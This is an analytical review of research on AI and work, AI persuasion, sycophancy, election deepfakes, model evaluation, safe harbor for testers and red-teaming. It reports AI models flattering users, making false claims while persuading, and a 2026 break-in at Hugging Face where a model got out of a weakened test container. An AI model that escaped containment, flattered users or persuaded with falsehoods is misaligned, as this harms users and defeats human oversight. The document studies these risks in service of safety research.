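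The best-known evidence on employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in which three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle affect, mainly using ratings made with GPT-4. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

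| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | about +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

The researchers found no economy-wide displacement. Their main figure, a 19% gap, comes from the last two rows. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the less exposed group would now have 110 and the more exposed group 89, which is 19% below 110. This does not mean 19% of young workers lost their jobs; the gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

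By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation. If the gap came only from employers' mistaken beliefs about AI, it might have begun to shrink by mid-2026. It widened instead, which is modest evidence that employers had found some real use for AI. The evidence would be stronger if AI were clearly the cause.

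Critics proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Higher rates make companies hire less, and some industries with many exposed jobs may be especially sensitive to them. But the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations.

Remote work is a more interesting rival explanation, because the jobs that a language model can help with are mostly done at a computer, and people can often do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so if managers find it hard to train them at a distance, they may hire fewer beginners in those occupations, with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using a classification of jobs that people can do remotely and Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work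 by occupation, and the gap persisted. Remote work could still account for part of the gap if it affects training in ways that an occupational average misses.

The pattern across occupations is another reason to suspect that AI played a part. The researchers used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models, which distinguishes handing a task over to the model from working on it together. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users handed tasks over, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complemented workers. Remote work and interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this difference. However, the data covers only one company's customers.

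Three findings count against a confident conclusion. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education an occupation requires, some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations. In a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar findings by others on young workers in the United States and Britain, so the pattern probably isn't peculiar to ADP's customers.

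On degradation, the study found that base pay had not adjusted as employment had. This counts against a simple version of Bender and Hanna's claim, in which most people keep their jobs at lower pay. But the data exclude freelancers and contractors, who are central to Nguyen and Mateescu's account, and don't cover monitoring or job content. They can also make degradation look like displacement. If a company replaces two junior copywriters with freelancers who clean up AI text for less money, its payroll shows two fewer jobs, even though people still do the work.

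The evidence so far supports neither a wave of mass unemployment nor the view that AI only makes jobs worse. If AI is the cause, displacement describes what has happened to young applicants in exposed occupations better than degradation does. For experienced employees, payroll data show little displacement and no general loss of base pay. The argument that AI degrades work relies on evidence from particular industries and from workers who are not on payrolls.

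In 2024, Nguyen and Mateescu pointed to cuts in junior jobs. Law firms were cutting paralegal positions, and in an Animation Guild survey most layoffs affected entry-level and junior staff. They worried about who would lose these routes into a profession. In Hollywood, women and people of color held more than 80% of entry-level positions but only a third of executive producer positions. An average employment gap doesn't show who loses entry-level jobs, and the effect at the top of the industry would take years to appear.

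They also saw a possible threat to experienced workers. The Stanford researchers found that employment had risen for experienced people in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice and hard to write down, and had fallen for young people in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. Nguyen and Mateescu argue that a model can pick up some tacit knowledge from records of work, such as the phrases a good call center agent uses to calm an angry customer. If so, experienced workers may lose their advantage once employers have recorded enough of what they know.

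### Is work a safety issue?

Hazra and colleagues want AI safety researchers to take up these problems. They say the field has concentrated on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophe, while the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity" at work. Some of their reasons are economic. People borrow and save expecting a fairly predictable income, so insecure careers disrupt household finances even before anyone is dismissed. Automation may also move faster than workers can retrain, and its profits may go mostly to those who own the systems.

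Hazra and colleagues' best argument is about control, which safety researchers already care about. Ordinary people influence governments and companies partly because these institutions need their labor. If AI replaced that labor, people could gradually lose influence even if no AI agent escaped or disobeyed. Hazra and colleagues take this argument from work by Kulveit and others on how human participation keeps institutions responsive.

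They also cite a study in which students who relied on GPT-4 while practicing mathematics did worse when they had to work alone. This matters for the oversight of AI because Dhanorkar and colleagues found that programmers tended to trust an agent on subjects they did not know. Companies that stop hiring beginners will later have fewer experts who can check an agent's work.

Hazra and colleagues recommend supporting displaced workers, improving the detection and labeling of AI-generated content, and including more groups in AI policymaking. They also recommend opening up training data and using collective licensing to pay the people whose work it contains. This would meet much of what Jiang and colleagues and the Authors Guild had asked for, though a collective license may give individual artists little chance to refuse.

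The paper is less convincing when it treats job insecurity as a result of "technical debt", a programmer's term for the problems that shortcuts in software cause later. A carefully built system can put people out of work just as easily. A safety researcher could also reply that such a system does exactly what its owner wants, so the remedy is labor law and taxation rather than research on AI models. This reply is reasonable for lost wages but weaker for lost control, because safety research is partly meant to keep people in charge.

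It is harder to argue that work should come first than that it should be included. Hazra and colleagues wrote before the break-ins of 2026 made the older safety concerns look less speculative, and the payroll records show no widespread displacement. Their proposal would bring more researchers to the subject but do less for workers' bargaining power, since the screenwriters won their terms by striking.

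## Did AI ethics scholars take AI persuasion seriously?

Hazra and colleagues complained that AI safety researchers studied manipulation but neglected AI's effects on work. AI ethics scholars had disagreed about machine-written propaganda before ChatGPT, when Bender and colleagues warned of it and Raji and colleagues had doubts. After 2023 some ethics scholars, most of them at Google, tried to say what makes persuasion by an AI wrong. Others argued that people worried too much about AI in elections. A government safety institute and social scientists ran the largest experiments on how persuasive AI is.

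### Harm in the outcome and harm in the process

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves.

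Rational persuasion and manipulation can both have bad results. A chatbot might give someone accurate reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder, which El-Sayed and colleagues call an outcome harm. Manipulation also causes process harm, because it interferes with how a person decides, whatever they decide. If a chatbot scares a smoker into quitting with invented statistics, the smoker is healthier but never had the chance to make an informed choice.

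AI companies mostly try to prevent harmful outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues think this works in clear cases. But advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, and developers can't foresee every case like this. They can more easily check whether a model claims false expertise or exploits fear, and change that. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore list six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by their risk of process harm, meaning harm from the way a model persuades.

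| Risk | Mechanism | What a model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Pretend to be a human or an expert |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Exaggerate a danger, or make users doubt their own sense of reality |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | Use a human name and simulate emotions |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flatter users, or agree with whatever they say |
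| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Leave out relevant facts, or present one option as the default |
| Lower | Personalization | Pick the arguments that matter most to this user |

A developer could instruct the model to avoid these behaviors, train a second program to detect them, or test whether the model can talk volunteers into something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

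### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

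Participants had 81% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's side when they debated GPT-4 with personal information than when they debated a human without it. GPT-4 without the information did about as well as a human. The researchers concluded that personal data made the difference, but withdrew that claim in September 2026. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error and found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The personalized model still beat the human opponents, but the experiment can't show that personalization was the reason.

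A much larger study had already suggested that personalization matters little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model information about the participant increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average.

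Facts, or what looked like facts, mattered more. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be persuasive. Training a small open model to persuade raised its effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build such a system too.

The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when they told a model to invent facts, it did not become more persuasive. The falsehoods may therefore be a byproduct of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues later published the study in Science.

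The two versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no reliable difference between model families, but it had at most five cases for each family, so it could easily have missed one.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who were harder to beat than ordinary online crowd workers, in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers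 did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

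The shifts are relative to those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 at human speed. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving false information.

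In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave from it.

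The comparison covers typed conversations between strangers, which suit an AI. People may do better face to face, or with an audience that already trusts them. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI text, so nobody could paste in prepared answers.

It is hard to say whether the AI persuaded people rationally or manipulated them. If each extra fact gave participants another reason to change their minds, the persuasion was rational to the extent that the facts were true. If participants took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, the AI was exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right. A filter for threats or fearmongering would miss this kind of manipulation, because each message might look like a well-informed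 argument.

### Flattery and attachment

Many people return to the same chatbot for months, and some treat it as a friend. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, who also worked on the 2026 experiments, and her colleagues argue that a companion someone talks to every day can change what that person wants. They say this undermines a common assumption in alignment research, where developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed in advance and ask whether the system meets them. "Socioaffective alignment" means fitting an AI system to human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life influence each other.

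Suppose a lonely man tells a companion chatbot that he wants to make friends. After six months of pleasant evenings with it, he says he no longer needs friends. A developer who asks only whether the chatbot gives the man what he wants now would call it a success. Chan and colleagues had raised a similar problem with recommendation systems that learn to change their users' tastes.

Flattery is one way such a relationship could form. A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to match a user's opinion, whether or not the opinion is right. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wei and others, who found that larger models were more sycophantic and agreed with users even on incorrect arithmetic. Training may encourage this, because developers often reward models for answers that people like. In 1997, Fogg and Nass found that, under some conditions, people thought better of their interaction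 with a computer when it flattered them.

Together, the two findings give reason to worry, but Wei and others measured what models say, and Fogg and Nass measured how people felt about being flattered. Neither study shows that flattered users make worse decisions or come to depend on the machine. The 2026 experiments suggest that warmth was not the AI's main advantage in a single conversation. When the researchers slowed the AI down, ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, while people's sense that it understood them fell by about 7. Rapport may matter more over months, but an experiment with one short conversation can't test that.

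### The case that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) concluded in *Misinformation reloaded?* that three fears about AI were overblown: that it would produce more misinformation, make misinformation more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. They drew on research in communication, psychology and political science.

More misinformation need not mean that people see more of it. False stories were already free and plentiful online, yet the average user read very few of them, and a small group of active partisans consumed most of them. These people tend to distrust institutions and often reject good information when they find it. AI does not increase the demand for falsehoods or the time people have to read them, so most of the additional misinformation would go unread.

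Better fakes would face the same problem, since most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. AI can also help journalists. Simon and colleagues cite a calculation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. As for personalization, a propagandist still has to pay to reach people, political advertising has small effects whether or not it is targeted, and language models had little information about individual users. The argument relies mostly on evidence from rich democracies, and the three researchers acknowledge that the effects could be worse elsewhere. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later applied the argument to voting.

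The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, who co-proposed agent advocates, and Arvind Narayanan tested the fear against the 2024 elections. Their essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

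Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that something similar to each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. A fake recording of President Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote, but a voice impersonator could have made it as easily. The News Literacy Project counted seven times as many crude edits, or "cheap fakes", as AI fakes in the American election. Cheap fakes work because people readily accept a story that fits what they already believe. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is extremely hard to convince anyone else, with or without AI.

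The WIRED list and the American count include only cases that somebody noticed. But *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used a different database and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for this. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, the restraint seen so far depends partly on laws and norms, and could weaken where nobody enforces them.

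### What the experiments answer

The skeptics were largely right about personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect, and Salvi and colleagues no longer claim that their experiment shows one.

The experiments count against the view that people who disagree are almost impossible to persuade. In the 2026 study, 48% of those who first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about false stories, and the experiments concerned policies, so the results don't refute them directly. But some of the claims that changed people's minds were false, and participants rarely noticed.

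Simon and colleagues had set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then misinform them, calling it entirely speculative. It is less speculative now. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. When people start the conversation themselves, nobody has to pay to reach them, which weakens the argument about distribution. A list of public deepfakes would not include these private conversations, so the 2024 review offers little evidence about them.

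None of the experiments shows that people would listen for long outside a study. In the 2026 study, the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and add that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. The evidence on trust is also limited. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but their own participants did not know what they were talking to.

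### Who studied it?

AI ethics scholars took persuasion seriously, though mainly as a moral question. They worked closely with safety researchers on the El-Sayed paper. Shannon Vallor and Daniel Susser, who write about the ethics of technology, worked on it with Toby Shevlane and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who are better known for work on AI safety. But 17 of its 20 authors worked at Google, including Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling, who had also worked on how AI assistants should treat their users.

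The experiments also came from a small group of researchers. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2026 study had worked on the one published in Science, and Britain's AI Security Institute supported it. Cost may be one reason, since few university groups can pay professional canvassers £140 an hour. These prominent papers suggest that a few groups with members from both fields studied persuasion, rather than the two fields taking it up broadly, but they are too few to show how many other ethics scholars touched on the subject.

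Both groups worry about the concentration of power. Bender and colleagues objected to it in 2023, and the 2026 experiments led Hackenburg and colleagues to a similar concern. Even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the most persuasive model, the company that built it could favor one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

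## What did they want changed in the testing of frontier models?

The persuasion experiments measured how talking to an AI affected people, but most tests of frontier models look only at what the model produces. From 2023 on, ethics researchers argued that such tests reveal too little about harm and often fail to measure what they are named for. They also thought companies had too much control over who could run tests.

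### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) set out the first complaint in detail in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel and Arianna Manzini, who later wrote about AI assistants. They took their main idea from system safety, a branch of engineering. When people and software interact freely in a complex system, harm can come from the interaction. An older approach, which examined each component for ways it could fail and added up the results, therefore works poorly for such systems.

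They therefore propose testing at three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works for some groups but not others. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

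Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation, a category that includes false medical advice. Suppose a health service wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. At the capability layer, pharmacists ask it 1,000 questions and find that 20 of the answers are dangerously wrong. They then repeat the questions in other languages, and testers try to trick the chatbot into recommending an overdose.

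At the human interaction layer, volunteers read descriptions of imaginary patients and use the chatbot to decide what each patient should take. Some volunteers ignore a wrong dose because the box lists a different one. Others get a dangerous answer because they forget to mention that the patient takes a blood thinner. The pharmacists' careful questions would never have revealed this mistake. The 2% error rate could therefore overstate or understate how often people would come to harm.

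At the systemic layer, the health service tries the chatbot in a few towns and compares calls to poison centers there with calls in similar towns without it. It also needs to know whether managers close the nurses' helpline to save money, since a nurse might have caught some of the errors. If people ask 100,000 questions a month, the chatbot gives about 2,000 dangerous answers. If one person in ten acts on such an answer, 200 people are at risk each month. If a pharmacist has to approve every purchase, the number might be ten, even though the chatbot's capability score is the same.

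Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 10, 2023, to see which layers researchers were testing. Most were at the capability layer, and three-quarters tested only text. They found four evaluations of audio output and none of video. Coverage was limited even for popular subjects. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 dealt only with text, and about one in six dealt with how systems link occupations to men or women. Few dealt with age, religion, disability or social class.

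The collection could not include tests that companies kept private, and counting tests does not measure their quality. The collection is also old, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, object that it is a static list limited to risks. They suggest a broader one that people could search and update. But their framework deliberately leaves out studies of real-world impact, which usually need human participants. Leaving those studies out is reasonable, provided someone else does them.

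Weidinger and colleagues suggest that model developers should be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build products on the models should study users, and governments and other outside bodies should study effects on society. But the outside bodies know least about how people use the systems, because the companies hold that data.

Studies of people and institutions are also slow. A company may replace its model before a year-long trial has finished, and the results may not apply to the new one. Weidinger and colleagues trace this problem to a well-known dilemma in technology policy: a product is easier to change early on, when tests predict its effects poorly, than later, when tests are more accurate. They recommend testing throughout, using forecasts and evidence from similar technologies at the start and monitoring after release. This helps, though a forecast based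 on an older chatbot is weak evidence about an agent that can order medicine on its own.

### Safety engineering and dangerous capabilities

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to supplement capability tests, which they called "critical, but insufficient". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more hostile. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", their term for replacing established safety methods and terms with poorly defined ones. Their subject was military AI, but the argument applies more widely.

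In fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and the builder must then show that the system stays below that level in its intended use. A dangerous-capability test instead checks whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and the company that built the model often decides what result would be too dangerous. A model that fails to help with the weapon may still be unsafe in a hospital or an air force.

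Evaluators can reply that a general-purpose model has no single intended use to analyze. Weidinger and colleagues describe this difficulty and suggest that evaluators list likely uses, beginning with the riskiest, and test the model for those. Someone who wants a weapon will ignore the intended use, so somebody has to find out what the model could help that person do. Capability tests can also reveal risks before there is a product to assess.

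This argument supports running the tests but gives little reason to rely on them. The two approaches can also be combined. For dangerous biological information, Weidinger and colleagues would test whether the model can produce it, then how hard it is for a person to use, and then how a resulting hazard might spread. We would need separate evidence to know whether capability tests have drawn money and attention away from safety engineering. A similar question arose in 2023 about whether concern over extinction distracted from present harms.

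The break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. It began during a dangerous-capability test and showed that the capability was real. But the test was itself hazardous: it ran with weakened safeguards, and its container failed. An engineer trained to list the ways an operation can go wrong would have had many questions about it beforehand.

### From a concept to a number

Adding layers does not help if the tests in them are bad. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, argue in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers face a problem social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. Nobody can directly observe "reasoning", "fairness", "democracy" or "ideology", and people disagree about what these words mean. The researchers adapt a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier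 published in 2001.

The framework has four levels. A background concept is everything people might mean by a word. A systematized concept is an explicit definition tied to observable things. An instrument is the procedure for observing them, such as a questionnaire, a set of scoring rules or a program. The measurement is the result. Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring how much an AI system's text demeans social groups. The table follows their example, with an added error in the last row.

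| Level | In the example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by text that demeans a group | The designers consult nobody from the groups and take their own understanding for granted |
| Systematized concept | The number of times certain patterns occur, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease | The list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational" |
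| Instrument | Human annotators, their instructions and the program that adds up their counts | A bug leaves one pattern out of the total |
| Measurement | The total for a sample of the system's outputs | The sample hardly mentions disabled people, so the system looks better than it is |

Using an accurate measurement can still cause harm. A company that uses the score to suppress demeaning text may also block a disabled person who wants help writing about insults they have received. Wallach and colleagues count such consequences as part of a test's validity, which makes validity partly an ethical matter.

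They say AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, gave paid online workers only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization counted as one. Weidinger and colleagues mention a study that found the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon" in a test of harmful stereotypes. Linking those words reflects knowledge about fishing, so a lower score on such a test may not be an improvement.

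Writing the definition down separately also lets more people take part. A disability organization can argue about what demeans its members without reading any code. Doctors and patients could decide in advance whether "false" medical advice includes a true statement that leaves out a serious side effect.

The results of a test can depend heavily on how its questions are worded. In her doctoral thesis, Johnson asked LaMDA, an early Google language model, about the importance of family in several nearly equivalent ways. Small changes, such as asking how "unimportant" family was, produced different answers. Someone who tested only one wording would have reported one of these answers as the model's view.

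Researchers can check a test against other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two traditional checks to the many tests of mathematical reasoning. The first is convergent validity, which means that if the tests all measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The second is discriminant validity, which means that scores on these tests should be less closely related to scores for different abilities. A simple statistical model then treats each score as partly the result of an unobserved shared ability, and partly the result of chance and peculiarities of the test. Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure the intended ability, because they may share a flaw. If the answers to all of them have leaked into the training data, for example, the scores will rise together.

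Wallach and colleagues also answer objections they say they have heard in conversation. One is that current tests "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer good enough once systems are in wide use. They answer "Correct" to the complaint that their method would take a lot of work. They are more persuasive about stereotypes than about tasks with a clear result. A programmer may see little need for social theory to find out whether a program runs. But somebody still has to decide whether passing a set of short programming exercises amounts to "software engineering", which is the kind of decision Wallach and colleagues have in mind.

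To make the method easier to use, *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) offers a standard form for writing down a systematized concept and a worksheet for checking it.

### How good are the existing benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the articles presenting them and answered the same questions about each. Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the institutions behind the review, so concern about the validity of benchmarks extended beyond ethics researchers.

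About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. If one model answers 71% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 73%, the second model's lead could easily be luck, because each score has a margin of error of about six points either way.

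Bean and colleagues give another example of how a convenient source of questions can mislead. Students take AIME, an American mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A language model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

Two reviewers reading the same article for the review agreed only moderately. The review also covers academic benchmarks, not the private tests on which companies base release decisions, which may be better or worse. Its findings don't establish that models are weaker than their scores suggest, since a badly designed test can also mark correct answers wrong. When Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath problems, it was repairing an instrument in Wallach and colleagues' sense, but companies had already been citing the scores.

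### Legal protection for outside testers

Company rules can stop researchers from using better testing methods. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service forbid users to get around a model's safeguards or generate hateful text. These rules are meant for people with bad intentions, but they also forbid researchers to test whether the safeguards work.

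The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. For example, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce existing images lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Only three of the seven companies they examined had a process for appealing suspensions. Companies could also take legal action, since American law allows them to sue people who enter a computer system without authorization or get around technical protections on copyrighted work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

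Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows published rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging the system, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

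To stop criminals from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, the proposal would make protection depend on conduct, judged afterwards. A person who sold stolen data would lose protection for breaking the rules, whatever they said about their purpose. Universities or nonprofits could also approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. Longpre and colleagues think it most important that companies not have the only say in what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did under their policies at the time.

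The proposal does not protect anyone from criminal law, so a researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures could still be prosecuted. It also does not let outsiders see inside a model. The evidence for the problem is informal and comes largely from conversations among people who do this research, who acknowledge that they could not hear from those who had been frightened off. But the rules themselves were public, and OpenAI widened its own safe harbor to include some research on model safety after reading an early draft.

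Most agents depend on the same few families of models, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work in many products, and sometimes on a rival's model too. A 90-day rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes that one company can fix the flaw. In 2025, Longpre and others followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for standard flaw reports, reporting programs that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected. The software industry already handles security flaws in a similar way. This is harder for AI because a company can patch a bug in a program, whereas a model retrained to refuse one harmful request may still comply with a reworded version.

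### Is red-teaming more than show?

Companies often answer demands for outside testing by pointing to red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. The practice comes from military exercises and computer security. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases of red-teaming, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises had little in common. Some teams looked for risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some were handpicked experts with plenty of time, and others were online workers with a time limit. People with limited time tended to repeat attacks that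 had already worked, so harder risks might go untested.

The public learned little from several of the exercises. Specific examples of the harmful behavior found were published in only three of the six cases. In one of those three, all 38,961 attacks were released, which helps others test their own models. Secrecy can be justified, since publishing an attack on a product in use also shows people how to carry it out. But without a standard for reporting, outsiders can't tell whether details were withheld for good reason or to hide a weak exercise.

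"Security theater" refers to measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues object to presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk. They don't say that all red-teaming is security theater, and they accept that companies may do it well in private. They list questions for organizers, such as which threat the exercise addresses, who is on the team, what would count as success, and who must fix what the team finds.

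A more basic limit is that red-teaming can show that a flaw exists but cannot show that there are none. It also does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the flaw. A red team might get the medicine chatbot to give a lethal dose after forty clever attempts, yet miss the case of a user who forgets to mention a blood thinner, because an attacker would not think to make an innocent mistake.

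Microsoft's red team responded to such doubts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes attacks on complete products as well as the models inside them. This partly does what Weidinger and colleagues wanted, although the company is describing its own work. Six months later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still argued that most efforts concentrated on technical weaknesses in models and ignored much of the knowledge built up over decades in computer security.

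### How much had changed by 2026?

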